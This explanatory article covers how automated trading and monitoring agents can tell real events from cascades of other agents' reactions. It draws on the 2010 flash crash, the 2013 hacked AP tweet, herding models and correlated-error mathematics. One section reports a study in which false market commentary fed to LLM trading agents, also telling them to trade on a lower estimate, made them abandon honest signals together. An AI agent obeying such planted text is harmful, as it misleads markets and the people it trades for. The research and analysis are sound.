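# How automated agents can tell real events from cascades of other agents' reactions

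## The problem, and the crashes of 2010 and 2013

Automated agents are programs that act without a person approving each step. They trade shares and futures, route traffic through computer networks, start and stop servers, and balance supply and demand on power grids. Most work among many other automated agents, and each one's actions change the data the others act on. For example, a program that sells shares pushes the price down slightly, and many other programs use that price as input.

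When a reading suddenly jumps, an agent has to work out why. The cause may be a *real event*, meaning a change outside the system of agents that affects what the agent should do, such as a loan default, a network attack or a server failure. Or it may be a *cascade*, a run of actions in which agents mainly respond to the effects of one another's earlier actions. Economists call changes from outside the system *exogenous* and changes generated by the agents' own interaction *endogenous*. The two can look the same in the first seconds, but they call for different responses. An agent that sells after a real default avoids a loss, but one that sells into a cascade gets a poor price and lowers the price that the next agent sees.

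Much of the evidence comes from financial markets, where exchanges record every order, and especially from two days. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, though no news explained the drop. On 23 April 2013, a smaller fall followed a false report of explosions at the White House. Traders use the term *flash crash* for a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours, as these did.

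### How an order moves a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an *order book*, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader who insists on a certain price leaves a limit order, which stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. The highest offer to buy in the book is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. A trader in a hurry sends a market order instead, which takes the best price in the book, then the next best, until it has traded in full. *Order flow* is the stream of buy and sell orders reaching the market.

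Suppose the book holds bids for 100 contracts at 1,000.00, 200 at 999.75 and 300 at 999.50. A market order to sell 50 contracts trades at 1,000.00 and leaves the best bid where it was. An order to sell 400 uses up the first two levels and part of the third, so the last trade is at 999.50. The price fell because the order was large relative to the book's depth, although nobody had learned anything about the underlying companies. Depth is the number of contracts waiting at and near the best price.

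*Price impact* is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price. One common rule of thumb, which Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, set beside several others, makes it grow with the square root of the order:

percentage move = σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is a normal day's trading volume and σ is the asset's usual daily volatility. If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for a quarter of a day's volume should shift its price by 2% × √0.25, or 1%.

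Depth comes largely from market makers, traders who post bids and asks at the same time, earn the difference, and try not to hold much for long. A market maker that has bought more than it wants cuts its bids or starts selling. In theory, some crashes start when a burst of selling exceeds what market makers can afford to hold. The remaining sellers can then find buyers only at a price low enough to attract them, and the market can crash even though nothing about the asset has changed.

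In such a case, the asset's *fundamental value* has not changed. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the facts about it, as distinct from its current price. For a share, those facts are mostly the company's future profits. Traders cannot observe fundamental value directly, so they look for signs of it in what other traders do. But heavy selling may come from somebody who knows that a default is coming, or from a pension fund that needs cash. In *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the British government, Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) traced feedback in markets to the dual role of prices, which reflect what traders know and do and also prompt them to act again.

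### Four causes of a sudden fall

The simplest cause of a price drop is true news about fundamental value. If a company's drug fails its trial, the share price drops to match the company's poorer prospects, and there is no reason to expect it to recover.

A large sale that carries no news can produce a very similar chart. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of stock-index futures that a rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up. World share prices plunged on 21 January, and the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by three quarters of a percentage point in response. The bank disclosed its sales only afterwards. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that a sale of that size should have lowered prices by 10.79%. The actual fall was 9.44%. If they are right, the Fed was responding to a fall that one seller could have caused, although the economy had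 many other problems that winter.

A false report does come from outside the market, but the event it describes did not happen. Agents that believe the report act just as they would on a true one.

The fourth cause is agents reacting to other agents. Zigrand and colleagues give the most basic case, a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One ordinary sale lowers the price to the highest of these levels, which triggers another sale that lowers it to the next level, and so on. If one of these sales doesn't lower the price enough to trigger the next, momentum traders, who sell whatever has been falling, may lower it the rest of the way. Every program in the chain follows a cautious rule, and none of them has any information about the asset.

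In practice, these causes mix. True news, a sale unrelated to any news, or a false report can each start a cascade. For example, bad news may justify a 2% fall but trigger enough stop-loss orders to make it 6%. An agent then does better to estimate how much of the fall each cause explains than to classify the whole fall as real or not, since neither label would be correct.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's method is one way to estimate how much of a crash a known sale can explain. They took about 400,000 orders that institutions had placed in US shares between 2001 and 2005 while moving portfolios from one manager to another, for reasons unrelated to news. From these they estimated how order size affects price, then scaled the result up to the whole market. The part of a crash that the sale doesn't explain could be due to news, speed, fragile conditions or a cascade. The size of that part is only a rough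 estimate. For the crash of 1929, the method predicts a fall of 46%, but the actual fall was 25%, so a twofold gap between the predicted and actual falls means little.

### 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. SPY, a fund traded on the stock exchanges, tracks the same index. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, published a joint staff report on the crash on 1 October 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an account-by-account analysis of every E-mini trade. All times below are Eastern.

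Before the crash began, political and economic news was already unsettling, volatility was high and order books were thin. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

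For some minutes, buyers absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, took many of the contracts, and slower buyers took others. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares against them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) summarised the regulators' findings on what happened next. After about ten minutes, the high-frequency firms began selling hard to get rid of what they had bought. They were soon buying from and reselling to one another at great speed, which produced a lot of volume but very little net buying.

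The steepest fall began at around 2:42, and the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts were left on the buy side of the order book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At that second an automatic safeguard at the CME halted trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of stop orders would otherwise carry the price outside a preset band, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the halt traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

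Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly or entirely while prices recovered, and finished the whole order in about 20 minutes, when several hours would have been normal. The program followed the same rule throughout and sold more contracts as the price rose than as it fell, so its selling alone cannot explain the shape of the crash, because other traders' willingness to buy had changed in between.

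A crisis in individual shares followed a few minutes later. Market makers' programs had stopped, as designed, when prices moved beyond certain thresholds, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. Several firms told the regulators that they "feared the occurrence of a cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. Experienced traders were trying to tell a real event from a cascade, and many withdrew while they did so. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

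### Why pacing sales by volume fed on other machines

Selling a fixed fraction of trading volume should normally limit a program's effect on the price, because high volume usually means many willing buyers. The rule fails when the volume consists of machines passing the same contracts back and forth.

A simple calculation shows how the loop speeds up the program's selling. Suppose traders with no connection to the program exchange B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k more times among fast traders. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, total volume is B + (1 + k)s, and the program sells 9% of that total in the next minute. With k at zero, its sales settle at about 0.10B a minute. With k at five, they settle at about 0.20B, twice the rate, even though no more outside buyers have appeared. Once k is above about ten, each contract sold leads to more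 than one further sale in the following minute, so the rate keeps rising.

The values of k here are only illustrative, but the trading record supports the same conclusion. If the program kept to its 9%, its 35,000 sales by 2:45 imply that the whole market traded about 390,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Some of the volume certainly went to buyers who kept what they bought, but the intermediaries were trading far more contracts than they could hold, and the program could not tell the two kinds of volume apart. Albert Kyle, one of the study's co-authors, stated in his 2014 lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that the fast traders' volume sped up the sale and probably increased its price impact.

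Zigrand and colleagues had described the same loop in 2011, calling it plausible whether or not the official account proved complete. They worried that neither the regulators' findings nor the recommendations that followed appeared to mention feedback loops explicitly.

### Competing explanations of the 2010 crash

The regulators blamed a large, badly executed sale in a market that was already weak. That accounts well for when and where the trouble started, but less well for the size of the fall. The full order came to about 1.5% of a normal day's trading, and Kyle and Obizhaeva's method predicts that a sale that big would lower the price by 0.61%. The actual drop was 5.12%. By that estimate, the sale explains about an eighth of the fall, and the true share may be lower, since the program had sold less than half its contracts when the price hit bottom. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually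 fast selling magnified the impact. But the program sold fast because it was responding to other machines' trades, so the effect of the sale can't be cleanly separated from that of the cascade.

Kirilenko and colleagues help explain why the buying ran out. An order for 75,000 contracts met intermediaries who together would hold at most 6,000. Surprisingly, the fast traders' inventories moved with the price in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, while the slower market makers' pattern changed. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), had stressed that the fast traders made the fall worse by passing contracts around like a hot potato. The two findings are compatible, because a trading rule that is harmless on one day can deepen a crash on another without changing. This makes it harder to spot a cascade by looking for agents that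 behave oddly.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, examine a different weak point, the link between the E-mini and SPY. Both follow the same index, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together by buying whichever is cheaper. According to Yueshen's own summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, that link broke shortly before the crash, and the shares that first showed a break were also the first to fall. At the widest gap, the E-mini was on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. The mutual fund was cut off from buyers in the stock market and had to sell to a much smaller pool, which they estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They call their evidence that the broken link was a cause "suggestive", which seems fair. A broken link fits the depth of the fall in one instrument, but a gap between two prices can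 as easily be an effect of a crash as a cause.

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London. The CFTC (2015) charged him with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give a false picture of supply or demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, at least three or four price levels above the best ask, and moved them whenever the market moved. The CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he admitted the conduct and accepted more than $38 million in penalties. On the day of the crash, the program's orders totaled between $170 million and over $200 million, or 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The court found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. But he cancelled the orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest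 fall, so they could have affected that fall only through the impression they had already made.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested that possibility with the complete order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found little or no relation between imbalances deep in the book and later price moves, and concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's orders. In their view, the large sale and the day's nervous conditions were together enough to cause it. They allowed that his orders might still have contributed if some programs were watching the deep part of the book and left the market because of what they saw there, which nobody can now rule out.

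Aldrich and colleagues also offered another explanation for the recovery, which most accounts credit to the five-second halt because prices turned right after it. Reports of SPY trades on the public data feed had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark these reports as late, as the rules required, and the recovery began immediately after that. Traders who could not trust their data may have withdrawn, then returned once the labels told them which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary, and they allow that the halt may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. Because the halt and the labels came seconds apart, it is not possible to tell from this crash alone which of them led to the recovery.

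The large sale is the most likely trigger of the crash, and the buyers' limited capacity is the most likely reason it went so deep. There is a fairly strong case that Sarao was not a main cause, despite his admissions, because admitting what he did doesn't show that it caused the crash. Nobody has found an outside event that explains it. Compliance Week reported that the regulators' preliminary review, published within weeks, found no evidence of a mistyped order, computer hacking or terrorism.

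All of that took months or years to establish. An agent trading that afternoon had much less information. The CME published the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book and the price and size of every trade, but not the traders' names.

| Time | What an agent could have known | What it could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Bad news, high volatility, a thin book, large sell orders resting a few levels above the best ask | That one trader meant to cancel many of those orders |
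| 2:32 to 2:41 | Falling prices and rising volume | That one seller had 75,000 contracts to sell and paced them by volume alone |
| 2:42 to 2:45:28 | A vanishing buying side, and an E-mini cheaper than SPY | How much of the volume was fast traders dealing with one another |
| 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 | That the exchange had halted trading, and that no news had appeared | Whether any news was about to appear |
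| After 2:45:33 | Rising prices, still with no news | Why the recovery had begun |

The gap between the E-mini and SPY was probably the most useful clue in the middle column. News about the economy should move both by the same amount, so a wide gap suggests a problem with how the market is working. Yueshen thinks a measure of such gaps might give three to ten minutes' warning. But an agent that took its SPY prices from the delayed public feed would have compared a live E-mini price with a SPY price up to 90 seconds old. The lack of news at 2:44 was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. It ruled out very little, because prices can move on a real event before any headline appears.

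### 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time, somebody with access to the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, posted a message. KQED (2013) gives its text as "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The account had nearly two million followers and was normally very reliable.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped at once. Estimates of the fall in news reports that day ranged from about 100 points to more than 150. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) gives the most precise figures, a drop from 14,697 to 14,554, which is 143 points or just under 1%. The larger S&P 500 fell 0.93%. Its total value was about $14.6 trillion, so the loss was about $136 billion, close to the Reuters estimate of $136.5 billion that International Business Times and others repeated. This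 was a paper loss, measured at the lowest point. People who sold near the bottom permanently lost a far smaller sum to the people who bought from them.

At 1:12, five minutes after the tweet, AP said that hackers had taken over its account and that the report was false, according to its market report (Associated Press, 2013). The White House spokesman, Jay Carney, told reporters that the president was fine and that he had just been with him. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, ABC News reported in *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). By 1:45 the Dow was more than 120 points above the previous day's close, Memmott (2013) wrote for NPR. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian president, claimed the hack.

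Even at 1:07, an agent had ample reason to doubt the report, though no proof that it was false. The message was missing from AP's news wire, the service through which the agency supplies other newsrooms, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out. This was very strange for a story of that size. Techyes' *AP Twitter account hacked, makes false claim of explosions at White House* (2013) noted a stray capital letter on "Explosions" and the use of the president's first name, both odd for an organisation known for its style guide. Data attached to the tweet showed that its writer had posted it directly from the web, according to Tempo's *White House Attack Hoax Affects Dow Jones*, which would have helped an agent that kept a record of how AP normally posted. The same Syrian group also appeared to have hacked NPR's website only eight days earlier, so a hijacked news account was plausible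 that week.

Between 1:07 and 1:12, the markets gave little evidence of whether the attack was real. Oil fell, and so did the yield on ten-year US government bonds as traders moved into safer assets, just as they would have after a true attack. The agreement between stocks, oil and bonds was not confirmation, because people and programs in all three markets were reacting to the same tweet. The retweets were no better as evidence. A witness would have helped, and many reporters were at the White House for the daily briefing. AP's own correspondent there, Julie Pace, told them that the account had been hacked, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. After 1:12, an agent needed only to read the denial and judge whether it, too, might come from a hacker. The White House's statement resolved that doubt because it came from a separate source with direct knowledge.

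It is unclear how much of the 1% fall came from agents that read the tweet and how much came from agents that only saw prices falling. Both kinds existed. Two years earlier, Zigrand and colleagues had described trading systems with a component that scans headlines for tags and immediately passes them to the system's other parts. If such systems sold first, stop-loss and momentum programs may well have followed, in which case a false report started the fall and a cascade deepened it.

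In 2013 an agent could check a claim about a named person in a named building. People were in that building, and the answer was public within five minutes. An agent looking for a report to explain the 2010 crash would have found none, and still would not have known whether a real event had caused the fall. The evidence it needed was in the trading itself, and much of that was hidden from it. The regulators, who could see every account, took almost five months to publish their explanation, and economists still disputed parts of it years later.

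## How much other agents' reactions reveal

Another agent's sale is evidence because the seller may know something, for example that a default is coming. But sellers also watch one another, so an agent can easily count the same piece of information many times.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence as how much more probable an observation is if a real event happened than if none did. If an agent sells 60% of the time after a real event and 40% of the time without one, its sale has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and an observer should multiply the odds of a real event by 1.5. If the starting probability is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, one sale raises the probability to about 3%. The observer should multiply by 1.5 again for a second sale only if the second seller did not react to the first and does not share its mistakes.

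### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how agents that learn from one another's choices can enter an *information cascade*. The cascade begins once an agent's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on its own information. A chain of stop-loss orders is a different kind of cascade, because no program in the chain infers anything from the others' sales.

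In a simple version, an asset is equally likely to be overpriced or underpriced, and its price never changes. Agents decide one at a time whether to buy or sell. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and each can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The first agent follows its signal. Suppose it sells. If the second agent's signal also favours selling, it sells too. If not, the two signals cancel out, and it may as well choose at random. Suppose it sells, for either reason. The third agent should then sell even if its signal favours buying, because the two earlier sales outweigh one signal. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third sale. It sells for the same reason, as does every agent after it.

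With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of an agent acting alone. Ten sales in a row imply odds of only about 3 to 1 that the asset is overpriced. An observer who treated each sale as an independent signal would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1.

Such a crowd can also change direction suddenly. Everyone in it is relying on one or two early signals, so a modest public announcement may outweigh them. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why mass behaviour is often fragile.

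### What changes when the price can move

Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that a moving price prevents this simple kind of herding. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and earlier purchases have raised its price to 65, the best estimate from the trades so far. An agent whose own signal is right 70% of the time should value the asset at 81 if the signal is good and at 44 if it is bad. The agent therefore still buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one, so other agents can still learn about its signal from its trade.

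Herding returns when the market is also unsure whether any event has occurred. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models on a laboratory version of this problem. An asset starts at 50 and has a 15% chance of an event that moves its value to 0 or 100. If an event occurs, 95% of traders are informed, meaning they know about the event and have a signal of its direction that is right 70% of the time. The rest trade at random, as all traders do when no event occurs.

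An informed trader knows that most other trades are informed too, so each purchase it sees more than doubles its odds that the asset is worth 100. The market maker who sets the price does not know whether an event has occurred, and puts the chance that any given trade is informed at only 14%. Each purchase therefore raises the market maker's odds by 17%. In a revised version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round with four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade. The price had reached 62, but an informed trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought it. Two more purchases than sales are enough to make such herding profitable.

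Avery and Zemsky found that such herding need not distort prices much, because market makers give less weight to trades made during it. Serious mispricing becomes possible when market makers are also unsure how good the traders' information is, because they may then mistake a herd of poorly informed traders for well-informed ones.

Like the market maker, an automated agent that sees only the trading does not know whether there was an event, so it should learn less from each trade than an insider would.

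### An estimate from market data

Herding is hard to measure in a real market because nobody can see traders' private signals. Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, inferred them by fitting a model like Avery and Zemsky's to 1995 trades in one US company, Ashland Inc. They estimated that events occurred on 28% of the year's 252 trading days. On those days, about 42% of traders were informed, but their signals pointed the wrong way 39% of the time.

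Herding was common but usually slight. In 37% of trading periods, at least some informed traders would have sold despite a good signal, and these spells lasted about 26 minutes on average. On event days, an average of 4% of the informed traders with good signals would have herded into selling, and 2% of those with bad signals into buying. The published version, Cipriani and Guarino (2014), reports the same two shares. On some days the share was much higher, with up to 29% herding into selling. On average, herding moved the price by 4% of the asset's value from where it would otherwise have been.

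These figures depend heavily on the model, which identified event days from trading rather than news. They also describe a market of mostly human traders thirty years ago. Even so, they give a rough idea of how much a single trade reveals. The estimates imply that, at the start of a day, a sell order was about 1.5 times as likely if a bad event had occurred as if no event had. One order is therefore weak evidence, but many orders together can be strong evidence. By the close, the model's probability that an event had occurred was at least 90% or at most 10% on 87% of days. Reaching that level of certainty took about 150 observations a day, and an agent facing a sudden fall has far less time.

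### The effective number of agents

Evidence adds up more slowly when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents each estimate the same quantity, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average error comes from N individual variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by N²:

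variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For n independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of agents*, the number of independent agents whose combined evidence would equal that of the correlated group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

However many agents join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

For example, suppose a real event has a prior probability of 2% and an agent sees 50 others sell. Each sale reveals a signal with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the 50 sales together multiply the odds of a real event by 1.5^50, which is more than 600 million. That leaves about one chance in 13 million that nothing happened.

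With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 sellers count as only 50/25.5, or 1.96, independent sellers. The total is 1.96 × 0.405, or 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The probability of a real event rises from 2% to about 4.3%. A thousand sellers would barely change this probability, since they would count as just under two independent sellers.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of the 50 sellers | Probability of a real event |
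|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Over 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0% |

The calculation is exact only if the observer can see the signals. A sale shows only that the seller's signal was bad enough to act on, so in practice the formula is an approximation. A bigger difficulty is that even small correlations change the result a lot. An agent that estimated r at 0.05 when it was really 0.2 would be 88% sure of an event that had only a 12% chance of being real.

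### Agreement that counts and agreement that doesn't

In the formula, r is the correlation of the agents' errors, which can be very different from the correlation of their actions. Suppose 50 monitoring programs, each on its own machine with its own connection, all report that a server is down. If the server has failed, they agree because each observed the failure. If it were running, a few might raise a false alarm, but it's very unlikely that all 50 would do so at once, so their agreement is strong evidence that the server is down.

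Now suppose all 50 programs get their information from the same status page. An error on that page would set off every alarm, so the 50 alarms together provide about as much evidence as one. The same is true if one program checks the server and the other 49 copy its alarm.

To estimate r, an agent needs past cases in which the truth later became known. False alarms are the most useful, because they show how often the others were wrong together. If the agent measured how often the others act alike, it would also count the times they correctly responded to the same event. It would then set r too high and dismiss good evidence.

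Copying and shared flaws can produce the same r, but the order of actions may distinguish them. Copiers act after the agent they copy, while agents with a shared flaw can all go wrong at the same instant, even without any contact.

The correlation between agents' errors, r, can also change abruptly. The false tweet of April 2013 gave the same wrong information to programs with different strategies, whose errors may have had little in common a minute earlier. An estimate of r from quiet days would have been far too low at that moment.

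### Combining reports when the correlation is unknown

Engineers face the same problem in sensor networks. Suppose several radar stations are tracking an aircraft. Station A sends its position estimate to station B, which merges it with its own estimate and passes the result to station C. If C then sends a merged estimate back to A, part of what A receives is its own data. If A treats this as new evidence, it counts that data twice. After a few rounds, all the stations can assign high confidence to a wrong position.

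*Covariance intersection*, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in the 1990s, prevents this even when nobody knows the correlation. To combine two estimates a and b with error variances A and B, it uses a weight w between 0 and 1:

1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B

c = C × (w × a/A + (1 − w) × b/B)

Here c is the combined estimate and C is the variance assigned to it. The user normally picks the w that makes C smallest. If the errors were independent, both estimates would get a full weight of 1. In covariance intersection the two weights add up to 1, so repeating the same data can't make the result look more precise. As long as A and B don't understate the error variances of the original estimates, C never understates the error variance of the combined estimate, whatever the correlation.

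This safety reduces precision. For a single quantity, such as a price, the best w is always 0 or 1, which means using the more precise estimate and discarding the other. Combining helps when the estimates are precise about different quantities. Suppose one radar has an error variance of 1 north to south and 4 east to west, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction. If the errors were known to be independent, the variance would be half that, 0.8.

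In the example of the 50 sellers, the weights would again add up to 1, so all 50 would count as one and the probability of a real event would be 3%. An agent using this rule would never mistake a cascade for a real event just because many others had joined in. But it would also arrive at 3% if 50 lenders had each discovered a default independently, so it would ignore overwhelming evidence. A later variant of the method reduces this problem by separating each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared. An agent could use that idea to give full weight to its own sensor while treating a crowd of traders as a single source.

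### Do agents built on language models make the same mistakes?

An *LLM agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. Many such agents run on the same few models, and developers train different models on much of the same text, so shared flaws are a particular concern. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar the models' trading decisions are.

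Researchers gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, varying the gap between price and fundamental value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and removed the part of its behaviour that the gap between price and value could explain. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning explained most of the variation in correlation, and a ranking based on users' preferences gave similar results. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, using models from several companies would not protect a market much.

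The leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about two independent ones.

The leftover behaviour behind that figure includes sensible responses to trends and analysts' views that every model saw, so not all of it is error. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are weaker evidence for the link with capability than 21 independent observations would be. Most of the models were small and cheap, so it is uncertain whether that link holds among the strongest models.

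Ross and colleagues then put LLM agents into a simulated market alongside programs that traded at random. The asset's fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Each LLM agent saw the price, its own holdings and a noisy but honest estimate of the value. As LLM agents replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely. With only LLM agents trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order matched how strongly each model traded when it saw a gap. Acting alike helped here because the agents all had good information.

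In a last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. Mixed, inconclusive commentary did little harm. When all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, the gap between price and value grew as more LLM agents took part. With only LLM agents trading, the gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order pushed the price towards the true value under mixed commentary, but under false commentary only 68% did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

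However, the false commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment cannot distinguish agents that believed the report from agents that merely followed the instruction. Each simulated market also used a single model, so the results don't show that similarity between different models caused the damage. They show that agents given an honest signal can abandon it together when they all read the same false text.

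### Why LLM agents can herd less and still move together

Hansen and Lee's experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. They repeated a 2009 study in which Cipriani and Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade in a laboratory market, with and without uncertainty about whether an event had occurred. Hansen and Lee replaced the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. On average, the models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions when an event was certain and 97% when it was uncertain. People did so in 46% and 51% of decisions, respectively. The models never herded, but they occasionally ignored their signal and traded against the crowd.

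Hansen and Lee call these decisions rational, but they were often not the most profitable. When it was uncertain whether an event had occurred, herding would have been most profitable in about 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded in those cases. Their explanations suggest why. In the round where the price was 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal and valued the asset at 30. It used only the signal's 70% accuracy and ignored the five earlier trades. A trader who took those trades into account would have valued the asset at 83.

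Once the prompt included an explanation of when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets in which every trader acted to maximise expected profit. Prices typically reached the true value sooner than when traders followed only their own signals. But in a few runs the early signals were misleading, and herding pushed the price far from the true value and kept it there.

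The findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate private signal and checked whether it would drop that signal to follow other traders. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same information and measured how similarly they acted. Agents that ignore each other may still sell at the same moment because they have read the same commentary or share the same flaw. Hansen and Lee make this distinction themselves and exclude the risk of many firms using similar models from their study.

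One of their side experiments shows how a shared flaw might work. They changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, apparently because it still treated red as bad and green as good, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. In a market full of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents would all have made the same mistake without copying each other.

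How much an observer can learn from 50 LLM agents' sales depends mostly on where the agents got their information. If each had its own source, their reluctance to herd makes the sales better evidence than 50 sales by people would be. But if they all read the same feed, the sales may be little more evidence than a single sale. The reluctance may not last, because the four models that showed it ignored the trading history, and newer models have since overtaken them. A model that used the history properly would herd whenever that was profitable, and its trades would then reveal less about what it knew.

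## Checking whether a reported event happened

When a sudden price move comes with a news report, an agent can check the report itself and rely less on what other agents' trades imply. It needs the report's *provenance*, the record of where the report came from and who passed it on. It also needs *corroboration*, support from another source that did not get the report from the first one.

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

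1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever first made the claim, and ask whether they were in a position to know.
2. Check that the channel is authentic, meaning that the account or website really belongs to the organisation it names and that nobody has hijacked it.
3. Check that the content is new.
4. Count only the sources that did not copy from one another.
5. Look for a trace that the event would leave outside the news, such as a court filing after a bankruptcy.

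| Check | Problem it can reveal | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| First source | A distorted quotation, or a claim by somebody who could not know | Seconds if the report links to its source, otherwise minutes or never |
| Authentic channel | An impostor or a hijacked account | Under a second for most impostors, minutes for a hijacking |
| New content | A reprint, or a mixture of old stories | Under a second with a good archive |
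| Independent sources | Many outlets repeating one claim | Seconds if they name their sources, otherwise minutes |
| Outside trace | An event that never happened | Seconds for a failed server, minutes to hours for a ship or a court filing |

The times are rough estimates, based partly on the cases below. An agent can run the checks at the same time, and it needs to run several because a false report can easily pass one or two.

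### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

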